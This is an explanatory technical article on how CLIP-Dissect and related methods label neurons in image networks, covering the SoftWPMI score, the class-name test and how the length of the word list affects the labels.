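# How the word list and CLIP's biases shape automatic neuron labels

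## What a neuron label is and how CLIP supplies one

Automatic neuron labelling is a technique from interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks. A program gives each unit in an image-recognition network a short text, often a single word, meant to name what the unit responds to. A person could instead look through pictures for each unit and describe it by hand. That gives good descriptions but takes far too long for a network with thousands of units.

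One such unit is number 453 of the 512 in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-18, a common network design. The network was trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Papers in the field call the unit a neuron, although in a convolutional network like this one the word means a whole channel. One filter passes over every part of the picture and produces a grid of numbers called the activation map. The average of the grid is the neuron's activation for that picture. To find out what neuron 453 responds to, researchers run a large set of photographs, called the probing images, through the network and rank them by the neuron's activation. The highest-ranked photographs are its top-activating images.

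*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) compares the labels that several programs gave this neuron. Network Dissection, which relies on hand-annotated pictures, gave "car". MILAN, which writes free captions, gave "vehicles". The paper's own method, also called CLIP-Dissect, gave "chevrolet". All three are sensible names for a neuron that responds to cars. They differ because the programs differ, particularly in the words available to them and the way they match words to pictures.

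### Labels from annotated pixels

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) treated every neuron as a crude segmenter, which marks the pixels belonging to some concept, and looked for the concept each neuron marks best. They needed pictures in which people had already marked the pixels, so they merged five existing collections into one, Broden, with labels for 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most of the labels are pixel masks, but scene and texture labels cover the whole picture.

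The procedure for a neuron $k$ starts with its activation maps on all the Broden images. Over all positions in all images, the program finds the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of the values exceed. It then enlarges each map to the size of the annotation mask and keeps the region above the threshold, which gives a mask $M_k(x)$ for each image $x$. If $L_c(x)$ is the annotators' mask for concept $c$, the score is the intersection over union of the two, summed over the data set:

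$$IoU_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums include only images with at least one label of the same category as $c$. Suppose the neuron's regions cover 1,000 pixels, the car masks cover 3,000, and the two share 500. The union is then 3,500 pixels and the score is about 0.14. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector for a concept when the score passed 0.04, and if several concepts passed, they chose the one with the highest score. The cut-off is a convention, and they found that moving it changed how many neurons counted as detectors but left the ranking of networks stable.

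The 0.04 threshold is lenient for small objects but can be impossible for large ones to reach. If the neuron's regions take up 0.5% of the annotated area and a concept's masks take up a larger share $f$, the score cannot exceed $0.005/f$, even when every one of the neuron's pixels falls inside the concept. Any concept that fills more than an eighth of the area therefore scores below 0.04.

The bigger restriction is the set of concepts available. A concept can become a label only if annotators have marked it, and Broden keeps only those with at least ten sample images. Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a neuron that matches a perfectly understandable concept will score badly if Broden lacks that concept. Oikarinen and Weng point out that Broden lacks the class names of ImageNet, the standard collection for training object classifiers. Later methods were more flexible but still relied on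 annotated images. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, joined Broden's concepts into logical combinations, and a 2020 version of Network Dissection replaced the human masks with the output of a segmentation model, which still needs annotated images for training. As recently as November 2025, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) wrote in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* that explanations of this kind are limited to predefined concepts because they depend on human annotation.

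### How CLIP scores a word against an image

CLIP makes the masks unnecessary because it gives a number for how well any text fits any image. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text and trained two networks together. One turns an image into a vector, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same dimension. Each training batch contained 32,768 image-text pairs, which gives about a billion possible combinations of an image and a text, of which 32,768 are real. Training adjusted both networks to raise the cosine similarity of the two vectors (their inner product after each is scaled to length one) for the real pairs and lower it for all the others.

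CLIP learned only from which text appeared with which image, not from annotators' descriptions of the images. A high similarity between a text and an image therefore means that such words tend to accompany such images. Those words usually describe the image, but not always.

To classify an image, one writes down a list of candidate labels, computes the vector $T_j$ for each and the vector $I$ for the image, and turns the similarities into probabilities with a softmax:

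$$p(t_m \mid x) = \frac{\exp(a\, I \cdot T_m)}{\sum_j \exp(a\, I \cdot T_j)}$$

Here $a$ is a constant that sets how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. The list can contain anything, but the sum in the denominator runs over every entry, so adding "chevrolet" lowers the probability of "car" for a given photograph. With the 1,000 ImageNet class names as the list, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy, the same as the original ResNet-50, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

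CLIP works slightly less well with single words than with sentences. Radford and colleagues noticed that the texts in their training data were rarely one word long, and that putting the label into the sentence "A photo of a ..." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3%. A single word can also be ambiguous. ImageNet uses "crane" for both the machine and the bird, and "boxer" can mean an athlete or a dog.

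### The three steps of CLIP-Dissect

Oikarinen and Weng (ICLR 2023) used CLIP, which scores single images, to label neurons. Their method takes a network, $N$ unannotated probing images, and a list of $M$ words.

1. CLIP converts all the images and all the words into vectors, and the program fills an $N \times M$ matrix $P$ with their inner products, $P_{i,m} = I_i \cdot T_m$.
2. The same images go through the network under study. For each neuron $k$ the program averages the activation map on each image and stores the results as a list of $N$ numbers, $q_k$.
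3. The program compares $q_k$ with every column of $P$ and gives the neuron the word whose column scores highest.

Each column of $P$ is one word's profile over the probing images, and $q_k$ is the neuron's profile over the same images. The third step finds the word whose profile best fits the neuron's. Plain cosine similarity works badly as a measure of fit. The default measure, SoftWPMI, compares how well a word fits the neuron's top-activating images with how well it fits the top-activating images of the layer's neurons in general.

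The first step doesn't use the network under study, so the matrix $P$ is the same for every neuron in every network. If CLIP associates a word too strongly with some kind of picture, that error is in $P$ before any neuron is examined.

The default list is the 20,000 most common English words, taken from a public text file that users can edit to get other labels. Labelling is also fast. On one Tesla P100 graphics card, Oikarinen and Weng labelled all the neurons in five layers of a ResNet-50 in 3 minutes 50 seconds. MILAN took 55 minutes 30 seconds, Network Dissection more than 4 hours, and Compositional Explanations well over 14 hours.

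### Relatives of the method

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) divides neuron labelling into producing candidate labels and choosing among them. CLIP-Dissect does only the second, and its candidates come from whoever wrote the word list.

Several other methods also use CLIP or a similar model to choose the label. Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, built FALCON, which crops the top-activating images to the active region, finds the closest captions in a huge web collection, and discards any word that also appears for similar images with low activation. For a neuron that responds to a breed of corded sheepdog, this removed "dog" and "white" and left "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". Srinivas, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025), in *SAND*, mask the parts of each image that do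 not activate the neuron before CLIP scores the rest. Ahn, Kim and Kim (2024), in *WWW*, select concepts with an adaptive form of cosine similarity and a threshold. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) represents each neuron as one vector in the space of a CLIP-like model, so that a user can search a whole network like a database. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts, on the grounds that the top-activating images alone are not enough to understand it. A CLIP-like model can score the concepts in place of annotators.

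Two methods use no word list. MILAN, from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), learned to describe a neuron's top-activating images from descriptions written by people. Describe-and-Dissect, from *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), captions the top-activating images, has a GPT model condense the captions into a few candidate labels, generates new pictures from each candidate, and chooses one based on how the neuron responds to those pictures. Working without a list removes one source of bad labels, but it makes the result depend on a captioner and, for Describe-and-Dissect, on an image generator too.

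### The class-name test

Nobody knows the right label for a hidden neuron such as number 453, but each output neuron has an obvious candidate, the name of its class. A network that sorts pictures into the 1,000 ImageNet classes has one output neuron per class, and training pushes the "sea lion" neuron to respond to sea lions. Oikarinen and Weng therefore ran their method on the output neurons as though their meanings were unknown, and compared the resulting labels with the class names.

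Oikarinen and Weng measured how well the labels matched the class names in two ways. Exact accuracy is the percentage of neurons that receive their exact class name, and it makes sense only when the class names are on the word list. The second measure scores a near-synonym higher than an unrelated word. A sentence encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2 (mpnet for short), turns the label and the class name into vectors, and the score is the cosine similarity between them, averaged over the neurons. Oikarinen and Weng also report the same cosine computed with CLIP's own text encoder, but that is a weaker check because a CLIP model chose the label.

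The test takes little effort to run and needs no human raters. It is also easy to do well on, because training ties each output neuron to a concept that has an English name. Training does not do this for hidden neurons, which are the ones people want labels for.

### What fixes a label besides the neuron

Once the scoring rule is fixed, the user of CLIP-Dissect still chooses three inputs. One is the word list, which determines the possible labels. A neuron that responds to something no word on the list describes still gets a label, because the third step always returns the highest-scoring word, however low its score.

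The CLIP model supplies the matrix. Oikarinen and Weng see an advantage in being able to replace CLIP with a better model without changing anything else. They also warn that the method works well only on images and concepts that CLIP handles well. For example, it might work poorly on a network that classifies astronomical images. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP is weak at several tasks, including classifying satellite photographs, detecting tumours in lymph-node tissue and counting objects.

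Both $P$ and $q_k$ depend on the probing images, which matter more than one might expect. Oikarinen and Weng changed only these images, keeping the same score and the same network, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. CIFAR-100, the third set here, consists of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Probing images | Exact accuracy, list of 1,000 class names | mpnet cosine, list of 20,000 words |
|---|---|---|
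| ImageNet validation set | 95.0% | 0.5257 |
| Broden | 70.5% | 0.3945 |
| CIFAR-100 training set | 46.2% | 0.3664 |

Fewer than half the neurons got their exact class name with CIFAR-100, although neither the neurons nor the words had changed. Even that figure is surprisingly high, given that CIFAR-100 has no pictures of dogs or birds. CLIP-Dissect still named the right breed for 46 of the 118 dog neurons and the right species for 22 of the 59 bird neurons. It labelled two heron neurons correctly from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Presumably the heron neurons activate slightly more on the same few dolphin pictures that CLIP rates as slightly closer to "heron" than the rest, and the score requires only this kind of agreement.

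## How the score picks a word

The heron neurons got their names because their activations matched the chosen words' similarities to the same pictures slightly better than other words' similarities, so the labels depend heavily on how the program measures a match. Plain cosine similarity between the neuron's activations $q_k$ and a word's column of $P$ gave an adequate label to only one of eight neurons that Oikarinen and Weng show. They suspect it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. The columns are also fairly flat, which probably adds to the problem. If a word's similarity is 0.20 on unrelated pictures and 0.30 on good matches, its column is nearly constant over 50,000 images, and the cosine mostly reflects that constant part.

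The default score, SoftWPMI (soft weighted pointwise mutual information), leaves those images out. It is easiest to understand by starting from WPMI, a simpler score that treats each image as either in or out of the top-activating set.

### Turning similarities into probabilities

For each probing image $x_i$, the program applies CLIP's classification softmax to the image's row of $P$, with the word list as the candidate labels. With $Z_i$ for the denominator, the probability of a word is

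$$p(t_m \mid x_i) = \frac{\exp(a P_{i,m})}{Z_i}, \qquad Z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \exp(a P_{i,j})$$

The paper defines $P$ as a plain inner product, whose size depends on the lengths of CLIP's vectors. Oikarinen and Weng's released code first divides every vector by its length, so each entry of $P$ is a cosine between −1 and 1. The code also gives CLIP each word alone, without a sentence such as "A photo of a ...".

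The constant $a$ controls how strongly differences in cosine similarity affect a word's probability. A word with similarity 0.30 gets 2.7 times the probability of a word with similarity 0.20 when $a = 10$, but only 1.2 times when $a = 2$. Both settings produce very flat distributions. If a list has 1,000 words and nearly all of them have similarity 0.20 to an image, a word with similarity 0.30 gets a probability of only about 0.27%, even with $a = 10$. The probabilities add up to one over the list, but they don't measure CLIP's confidence that a word is right.

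### WPMI

Let $B_k$ be the set of top-activating images of neuron $k$. Oikarinen and Weng define a word's fit to the set as the probability that all its images show the concept, and they compute it by multiplying the probabilities for the single images:

$$p(t_m \mid B_k) = \prod_{x_i \in B_k} p(t_m \mid x_i)$$

Multiplying the probabilities across images gives a tiny number. A probability of 0.001 on each of 28 images gives $10^{-84}$, so the program adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead.

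The fit alone would favour words that suit almost any picture. WPMI therefore subtracts a term for how well the word fits a random set of images. Nobody knows the true distribution of such sets, so Oikarinen and Weng use the sets they already have, which are the top-activating images of each neuron in the layer $C$:

$$p(t_m) \approx \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{j \in C} \; \prod_{x_i \in B_j} p(t_m \mid x_i)$$

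The score is the logarithm of the fit less $\lambda$ times the logarithm of this average:

$$\text{wpmi}(t_m, q_k) = \log p(t_m \mid B_k) - \lambda \log p(t_m)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily the score penalises a word for fitting other neurons, with no penalty at $\lambda = 0$. At $\lambda = 1$, the score is the logarithm of the ratio between the word's fit to this neuron and its average fit over the layer. Dividing by this average also cancels any advantage the word has equally on all images.

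The captioning method MILAN had already used the same expression, with $\lambda = 0.2$, in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. MILAN had to train two models to estimate the two probabilities, whereas CLIP-Dissect calculates both from the matrix $P$. MILAN needed the weight $\lambda$ because searching for the description with the highest unweighted score tended to produce disfluent text. CLIP-Dissect picks from a list of ready-made words, so $\lambda$ is only a setting to tune. Oikarinen and Weng used $\lambda = 0.6$, $a = 2$ and the top 28 images for WPMI.

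### SoftWPMI

WPMI needs a fixed number of images per neuron, but the right number is unknown and probably differs between neurons. Oikarinen and Weng's solution is to give each image a probability $w_i$ of belonging to the set. If the image belongs, it multiplies the word's fit by $p(t_m \mid x_i)$. If it doesn't, it multiplies the fit by 1 and so changes nothing. The expected factor is

$$w_i \, p(t_m \mid x_i) + (1 - w_i) = 1 + w_i \left( p(t_m \mid x_i) - 1 \right)$$

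Assuming that the images belong to the set independently of one another, the expected fit is the product of these factors. The same product replaces the hard one in the average over the layer, which gives

$$\text{softwpmi}(t_m, q_k) = \sum_i \log\left[1 + w_i^k (p(t_m \mid x_i) - 1)\right] - \lambda \log \left( \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{j \in C} \prod_i \left[1 + w_i^j (p(t_m \mid x_i) - 1)\right] \right)$$

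where $w_i^k$ is the weight of image $i$ for neuron $k$. If every weight is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to WPMI.

Oikarinen and Weng tried several ways of setting the weights and got the best results when they used only each image's activation rank. The image with the highest activation gets 0.998, the weights fall linearly to 0.97 at the 100th image, and all other images get 0. The other settings are $a = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$.

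These weights are hard to defend as probabilities. The ImageNet validation set has 50 pictures per class, so at least half of an output neuron's top 100 images must come from other classes, yet each of them counts as a member with a probability of at least 0.97. The weights are better seen as tuned settings. They limit how much a single image can lower a word's fit. However poorly a word fits the top image, that image's factor can't fall below $1 - 0.998 = 0.002$, so it can lower the logarithm of the fit by at most 6.2. For the 100th image the limit is 3.5.

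### Four scores on the class-name test

Oikarinen and Weng compared cosine, WPMI and SoftWPMI with a fourth score, rank reorder. For each word, rank reorder takes the 5% of images that activate the neuron most, rearranges their activations to follow CLIP's ranking of those images for the word, and measures how far the rearranged list is from the original. A smaller distance means the word is a better match.

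They ran all four on the output neurons of the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. The table gives averages over four sets of probing images: CIFAR-100, Broden, the ImageNet validation set, and the last two combined.

| Score | Exact accuracy, list of 1,000 class names | mpnet cosine, list of 20,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 10.38% | 0.2580 |
| WPMI | 61.20% | 0.4477 |
| Rank reorder | 68.38% | 0.4262 |
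| SoftWPMI | 76.78% | 0.4525 |

SoftWPMI's lead over WPMI varies. In exact accuracy, it is much larger when the probing images come from a different collection than the network's training images. With CIFAR-100 images, SoftWPMI got 46.2% of the class names right and WPMI got 23.8%. The figures were 70.5% and 47.1% with Broden, and 95.0% and 87.0% with ImageNet. On the method's default list of 20,000 words, the lead nearly disappears, and WPMI was slightly ahead with ImageNet images, at 0.5302 against 0.5257. The test also slightly favours WPMI, because Oikarinen and Weng chose WPMI's settings based on their results on the output neurons of a ResNet-50, and then compared the scores on the same kind of neuron.

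Cosine does better than the 10% figure suggests. The notebook released with the code also records the right class name's rank among the 1,000 candidates. With ImageNet images, cosine ranked it in the top five for 43.8% of the neurons. The average rank was 22.6 for cosine and 1.18 for SoftWPMI.

Cosine becomes competitive with a small change. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), a later paper from the same group, subtracts each profile's mean and cubes every entry before taking the cosine. Subtracting the mean removes the constant part, and cubing gives the most weight to images with extreme values. On the same test, this score did about as well as SoftWPMI in mpnet cosine and slightly worse in exact accuracy.

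Cosine, its cubed version and rank reorder score each word using only that word's column of $P$ and the neuron's activations. Adding words to the list, or neurons to the layer, therefore can't change the score of a word already on the list. WPMI and SoftWPMI scores depend on both the list and the layer, because they use a softmax over the list and an average over the layer.

### The other neurons in the layer

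The effect of the layer is easiest to see in very small cases (the derivation is the writer's own). If a user runs SoftWPMI on a single neuron, the average over the layer is that neuron's own fit. With $\lambda = 1$, the score subtracts this fit from itself, so every word on the list scores exactly zero and the method has no basis for choosing a label.

With two neurons, a word's score for neuron 1 depends only on the ratio $p(t_m \mid B_1) / p(t_m \mid B_2)$ and rises with it. The label is therefore the word that best separates neuron 1 from neuron 2. If neuron 1 responds to dogs in snow and neuron 2 to dogs on beaches, "snow" can score higher than "dog" for neuron 1 even when "dog" fits its pictures better.

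In a layer of several hundred neurons, a single neighbour usually matters much less. The score still can't exceed $\log |C|$, because the average includes the neuron itself and so is at least $p(t_m \mid B_k)/|C|$. This limit is 6.2 for a layer of 512 neurons and 6.9 for the 1,000 output neurons of an ImageNet classifier. If $n$ neurons fit a word equally well, the limit falls to $\log(|C|/n)$.

A neuron can still get a concept's label when other neurons share that concept, though. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, used CLIP-Dissect on vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, with 768 neurons in each layer they labelled. In the first layer of one network, 19 neurons got the label "green". The limit for a group of that size is $\log(768/19)$, or about 3.7, which is easily high enough for "green" to win. The practical danger is that labelling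 a hand-picked group of neurons separately from the rest of their layer can give them different labels than a run on the whole layer would, even with the same network and images.

### Where the word list enters

The word list affects the score through the softmax denominator $Z_i$, which sums over all the words in the list. The derivations and calculations below are the writer's own, based on the formulas and settings above.

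Take hard WPMI with $\lambda = 0$. The score is

$$\log p(t_m \mid B_k) = a \sum_{x_i \in B_k} P_{i,m} - \sum_{x_i \in B_k} \log Z_i$$

The sum with $Z_i$ is the same for every word. A longer list makes it larger and so lowers all the scores, but by an equal amount. The order of the words depends only on their total CLIP similarity to the top-activating images. A new word can win if its own total is high enough, but it can't change the order of the old words. (The code adds $10^{-7}$ to each probability before taking the logarithm, which disturbs this very slightly.)

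**With the subtracted average, new words can change the order.** The average over the layer is now

$$p(t_m) \approx \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{j \in C} \frac{\exp\left(a \sum_{x_i \in B_j} P_{i,m}\right)}{\prod_{x_i \in B_j} Z_i}$$

Each neuron's contribution has its own product of denominators. If the new words increase $Z_i$ by the same factor on every image, that factor comes out of the sum and the order doesn't change. If the new words fit some images better than others, the neurons that respond to those images lose influence on the average, so words that fit those neurons get a smaller penalty.

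Suppose a layer has two neurons, one for cows and one for dogs, each with 28 top-activating images that are all alike. The list has 1,000 words. "Pasture" has similarity 0.27 to the cow pictures and 0.20 to the dog pictures, "animal" has 0.28 and 0.30, and every other word has 0.20 to both. With the WPMI settings $a = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.6$, the cow neuron gets the label "pasture", which scores 0.61 higher than "animal". "Animal" fits the cow pictures slightly better, but WPMI lowers its score more because it also fits the dog pictures.

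Now the user adds 1,000 names of dog breeds, each with similarity 0.30 to the dog pictures and 0.20 to the cow pictures. The denominator grows 2.22 times on a dog picture and 2.00 times on a cow picture. Multiplied over 28 images, this difference cuts the dog neuron's weight relative to the cow neuron's to about a nineteenth of what it was. "Animal" loses most of its penalty and now beats "pasture" by 0.13, so the breed names have changed the cow neuron's label even though none of them came close to winning.

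**Soft weights have a similar effect even without the subtracted average.** Each image contributes $\log[(1 - w_i) + w_i \exp(aP_{i,m})/Z_i]$. Because of the added constant $1 - w_i$, $Z_i$ cannot be split into its own term as it was in the hard score. How much this matters depends on how large the probability is compared with $1 - w_i$.

Take an image on which one word has similarity 0.30, another has 0.25, and all the rest have 0.20, with $a = 10$.

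| | 1,000 words | 20,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word at 0.30 | 0.0027 | 0.00014 |
| Probability of the word at 0.25 | 0.0016 | 0.00008 |
| Log-score gap on any image, hard weights | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Log-score gap on the top image, $w = 0.998$ | 0.26 | 0.025 |
| Log-score gap on the 100th image, $w = 0.97$ | 0.032 | 0.0017 |

For instance, on the top image with 1,000 words, the two factors are $0.002 + 0.998 \times 0.00271 = 0.00471$ and $0.002 + 0.998 \times 0.00164 = 0.00364$, and the logarithm of their ratio is 0.26. With 20,000 words, both probabilities are small next to 0.002, so the factors are nearly equal and the logarithm shrinks to a tenth of its size.

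The longer list also changes how much the images count relative to one another. With 1,000 words the gap on the top image is 8 times the gap on the 100th, and with 20,000 words it is 15 times. When the probabilities are very small, the contribution of an image is approximately

$$\log(1 - w_i) + \frac{w_i}{1 - w_i} \, p(t_m \mid x_i)$$

so the image counts in proportion to $w_i/(1 - w_i)$. This is 499 for the top image and 32 for the 100th. Weights that look almost level, from 0.998 to 0.97, are in fact steep, and the ratio of about 15 is as far as a longer list can push them.

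If the two words keep the same similarities on all 100 images, half of the total gap comes from the top 26 images with a list of 1,000 words, and from the top 20 with 20,000. This shift is modest, but it can change which word wins when the scores are close. For example, suppose one word has similarity 0.30 and its rival 0.25 on the top 23 images, and the values are swapped on the other 77. Before the layer's average is subtracted, the rival wins with 1,000 words and loses with 20,000. The 19,000 added words have similarity 0.20 to every image, so none of them fits one image better than another.

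### Scores from different lists

Changing the length of the word list affects the size of the score far more than the order of the words. Suppose a layer has 512 neurons, and a word has similarity 0.30 to the top 100 images of one neuron and 0.20 to those of all the others. Every other word has similarity 0.20 to the top images of every neuron. By the same arithmetic, the word's full SoftWPMI score for its neuron is 6.2 with a list of 1,000 words, close to the limit of $\log 512$. With 20,000 words it is 0.83, even though CLIP, the neuron, the images and the word's advantage over the other words are the same.

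A score is meaningful only when compared with others from the same kind of run. Within one run, it can help distinguish correct labels from wrong ones. In the released notebook, with ImageNet images and the 1,000 class names, the correctly labelled neuron had the higher SoftWPMI score in 92% of pairs containing one correctly and one wrongly labelled neuron. With CIFAR-100 images, where more labels were wrong, this fell to 67%.

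Any fixed cut-off has the same problem, including the 0.16 that Oikarinen and Weng suggest for deciding whether a neuron is interpretable. They set it using the 20,000-word list. Dorszewski and colleagues noticed that the score depends on the words and the probing images, so they replaced 0.16 with each layer's mean score. With the same list, these means averaged between 0.17 and 0.21, depending on the network. Using the mean keeps a similar number of neurons in every layer of their transformers, usually 310 to 330 out of 768, which makes it easier to compare the kinds of concept in different layers. But because the cut-off changes with the layer, we can't tell from the number of neurons that pass whether one layer has clearer concepts than another.

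The score can also be averaged to rate a whole set of neurons. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) do this for sparse autoencoders in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*. These networks re-express a layer's activations using a much larger set of neurons, only a few of which are active at a time. Their starting network had 65,536 neurons and an average score of 0.154. They deleted more than half of the neurons, those that scored worst on this measure and on a measure of how well a neuron can steer a model's output. They then added about 2,000 new neurons trained to match chosen concepts, and the average rose to 0.244.

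Most of that rise comes from the deletion, since the neurons they kept from the original network already averaged 0.238. The size of the set may also matter, because SoftWPMI subtracts an average over whichever neurons the program receives. Scores for 65,536 neurons and for about 32,000 therefore have the same baseline only if it is computed from the same neurons.

Kulkarni and colleagues tested the effect of the scoring model by repeating the evaluation with seven CLIP-like models. The modified network scored higher than the original with all seven. But the original network's average score ranged from 0.154 to 0.220 depending on the model, a difference of more than 40% for the same neurons.

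## How the length of the word list changes the labels

SoftWPMI scores fall as the word list grows, so they can't be used to tell which list gives better labels, but the class-name test can. Oikarinen and Weng ran this test with lists of different lengths on the 1,000 output neurons of their ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, always using the ImageNet validation set as the probing images.

One of the lists was the set of concepts from Broden. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, count 1,198 concepts in it. (The category sizes that Bau and colleagues give add up to 1,376, perhaps because some names appear in more than one category.)

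| Word list | Entries | mpnet cosine | Cosine from CLIP's text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broden's concepts | 1,198 | 0.4201 | 0.7393 |
| Common English words | 3,000 | 0.4161 | 0.7456 |
| Common English words | 10,000 | 0.4696 | 0.7661 |
| Common English words | 20,000 | 0.5257 | 0.7900 |

Longer lists of common words give better labels. The mpnet cosine rises by 0.054 from 3,000 to 10,000 words and by another 0.056 from 10,000 to 20,000. The first step more than triples the list and the second only doubles it, so the improvement shows no sign of levelling off by 20,000 words. Longer lists probably help because they include rarer words, and many ImageNet classes have uncommon names. For example, ImageNet has well over a hundred dog breeds, and few of their names are among the 3,000 most common English words.

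Broden's list doesn't fit this pattern. It has fewer than half as many entries as the 3,000-word list, but does slightly better on one measure and only slightly worse on the other. All its entries name things that annotators found in pictures, whereas many entries in a list of common words are words like "because", which don't name anything visible.

The subject of the list therefore matters as well as its length. The same Broden list, which contains 267 of the 365 Places365 class names, scored 0.7024 on the output neurons of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. The probing images were different too, so this isn't a strict comparison. The 1,000 ImageNet class names, the shortest list that Oikarinen and Weng tried, scored 0.97 on the ImageNet network. They conclude that the method works better when the list is larger, closer to the training data, or both. Their experiment can't separate the two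 effects, because the longer lists of common words presumably also contained more of the right words.

### A mixed list that beats 20,000 words

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* compares word lists on hidden neurons, where the class-name test doesn't apply. It describes a neuron with a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2 × "dog" plus 1 × "pet". A model estimates the probability that each concept is present in an image, and the weighted sum of these probabilities is the predicted activation. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations over 10,000 images not used to produce the description. A perfect prediction would score 1.

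One version of SigLIP builds the descriptions and another scores them. SigLIP is a relative of CLIP that evaluates each text-image pair separately. The neurons come from the second-to-last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50.

| Word list | Entries | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet names, Broden's concepts and common nouns | 8,438 | 0.3772 |
| Common English words | 20,000 | 0.3561 |
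| ImageNet names | 1,000 | 0.3378 |

The mixed list did best, with fewer than half as many entries as the list of common words. The paper suggests this may be because the 20,000 common words are noisier and lack some precise terms, such as class names, that help to describe ImageNet pictures. The class names alone did worst here, although no list can beat them on the class-name test. Hidden neurons respond to many things that aren't ImageNet classes, so a list without words for colours, materials or scenes is at a disadvantage.

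These differences are probably real, since the paper gives an uncertainty of only 0.002 for the score of 0.3772, but they are fairly small. Replacing SigLIP with an older CLIP model to build the descriptions lowered the score to 0.3243, a drop more than twice as large as the one from switching to the 20,000 words.

The result applies only partly to CLIP-Dissect. A description here contains 4.7 concepts on average, so the method can often make up for a missing word by combining others, whereas CLIP-Dissect assigns only one. SigLIP's probability for a word also doesn't depend on the other words on the list. The 20,000-word list therefore did worse because of which words were available and which of them the fitting procedure selected, not because of the softmax effects that change SoftWPMI scores.

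### How chance errors grow with the list

A longer list also gives the program more chances to pick a wrong word by luck. The program measures each word's fit on a limited number of images, so every measurement is slightly off. Because it picks the word with the highest measured fit, it tends to favour words whose fit it has overestimated. The largest overestimate is likely to be bigger when the list has more words.

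Yan and colleagues derived a limit on this error. Let $\text{sim}(f, c)$ be the fit between neuron $f$ and concept $c$ over all the images that could have been in the probing set, and let $\widehat{\text{sim}}(f, c)$ be the fit measured on the actual probing set $D$. For a single concept, let $r(f, D, \delta)$ be an error that the measurement reaches with probability at most $\delta$. The chance that at least one of several measurements goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a rule known as the union bound. If each of the $|C|$ concepts on the list has a chance of at most $\delta/|C|$ of going wrong, the chance of any going wrong is at most $\delta$. This gives their Theorem 3.1, which holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

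$$\sup_{c \in C} \left| \widehat{\text{sim}}(f, c) - \text{sim}(f, c) \right| \le r\left(f, D, \frac{\delta}{|C|}\right)$$

In the worst case, the program overestimates the chosen word's fit by $r$ and underestimates the best word's fit by $r$. The chosen word's true fit is therefore at most $2r$ below that of the best word on the list.

The size of $r$ depends on how one measures fit. The simplest measure is accuracy. Each image either activates the neuron or doesn't, and either shows the concept or doesn't, and accuracy is the share of images on which the two agree. For $n$ probing images, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives

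$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 probing images, $\delta = 0.05$ and 1,000 words, the logarithm is $\log 40{,}000 = 10.60$, so $r = \sqrt{10.60/20{,}000} = 0.0230$. With 20,000 words, the logarithm rises to $\log 800{,}000 = 13.59$ and $r$ rises to 0.0261.

Precision, another measure that Yan and colleagues cover, is the share of the activating images that show the concept, so $n$ is the number of activating images. If they make up 5% of the 10,000, $n = 500$.

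| Words on the list | $r$ for accuracy | Largest shortfall, $2r$ | $r$ for precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0230 | 0.046 | 0.103 |
| 3,000 | 0.0242 | 0.048 | 0.108 |
| 10,000 | 0.0254 | 0.051 | 0.114 |
| 20,000 | 0.0261 | 0.052 | 0.117 |

A list 20 times as long raises the bound by only 13%, because the length enters through a logarithm under a square root. Increasing the number of probing images from 10,000 to about 12,800 would cancel this increase, so chance errors are a weak reason to keep a list short.

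The bound is high even for short lists, though. Suppose a neuron activates on 5% of the images (this example is the writer's own calculation). A word that fits the neuron perfectly has an accuracy of 1. A word that describes none of the images still has an accuracy of 0.95, because it agrees with the neuron about all the images that don't activate it. The gap between the two is only 0.05. With 1,000 words, the guarantee is barely strong enough to rule out the useless word, and with 20,000 it is too weak. Real errors are usually much smaller than the bound, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case. When the true accuracy is 0.95, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of only about 0.002.

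Yan and colleagues checked their theorem on artificial data. They generated a neuron and 1,000 concepts, picked the concept with the highest measured fit, and recorded how far its true fit fell short of the best concept's. Over 1,000 repetitions, the 95th percentile of the shortfall was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as the theory predicts, where $n$ is the number of images. The simulation supports the formula's dependence on $n$ but doesn't test its dependence on list length, because the list always had 1,000 concepts.

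### What it takes for the right word to win

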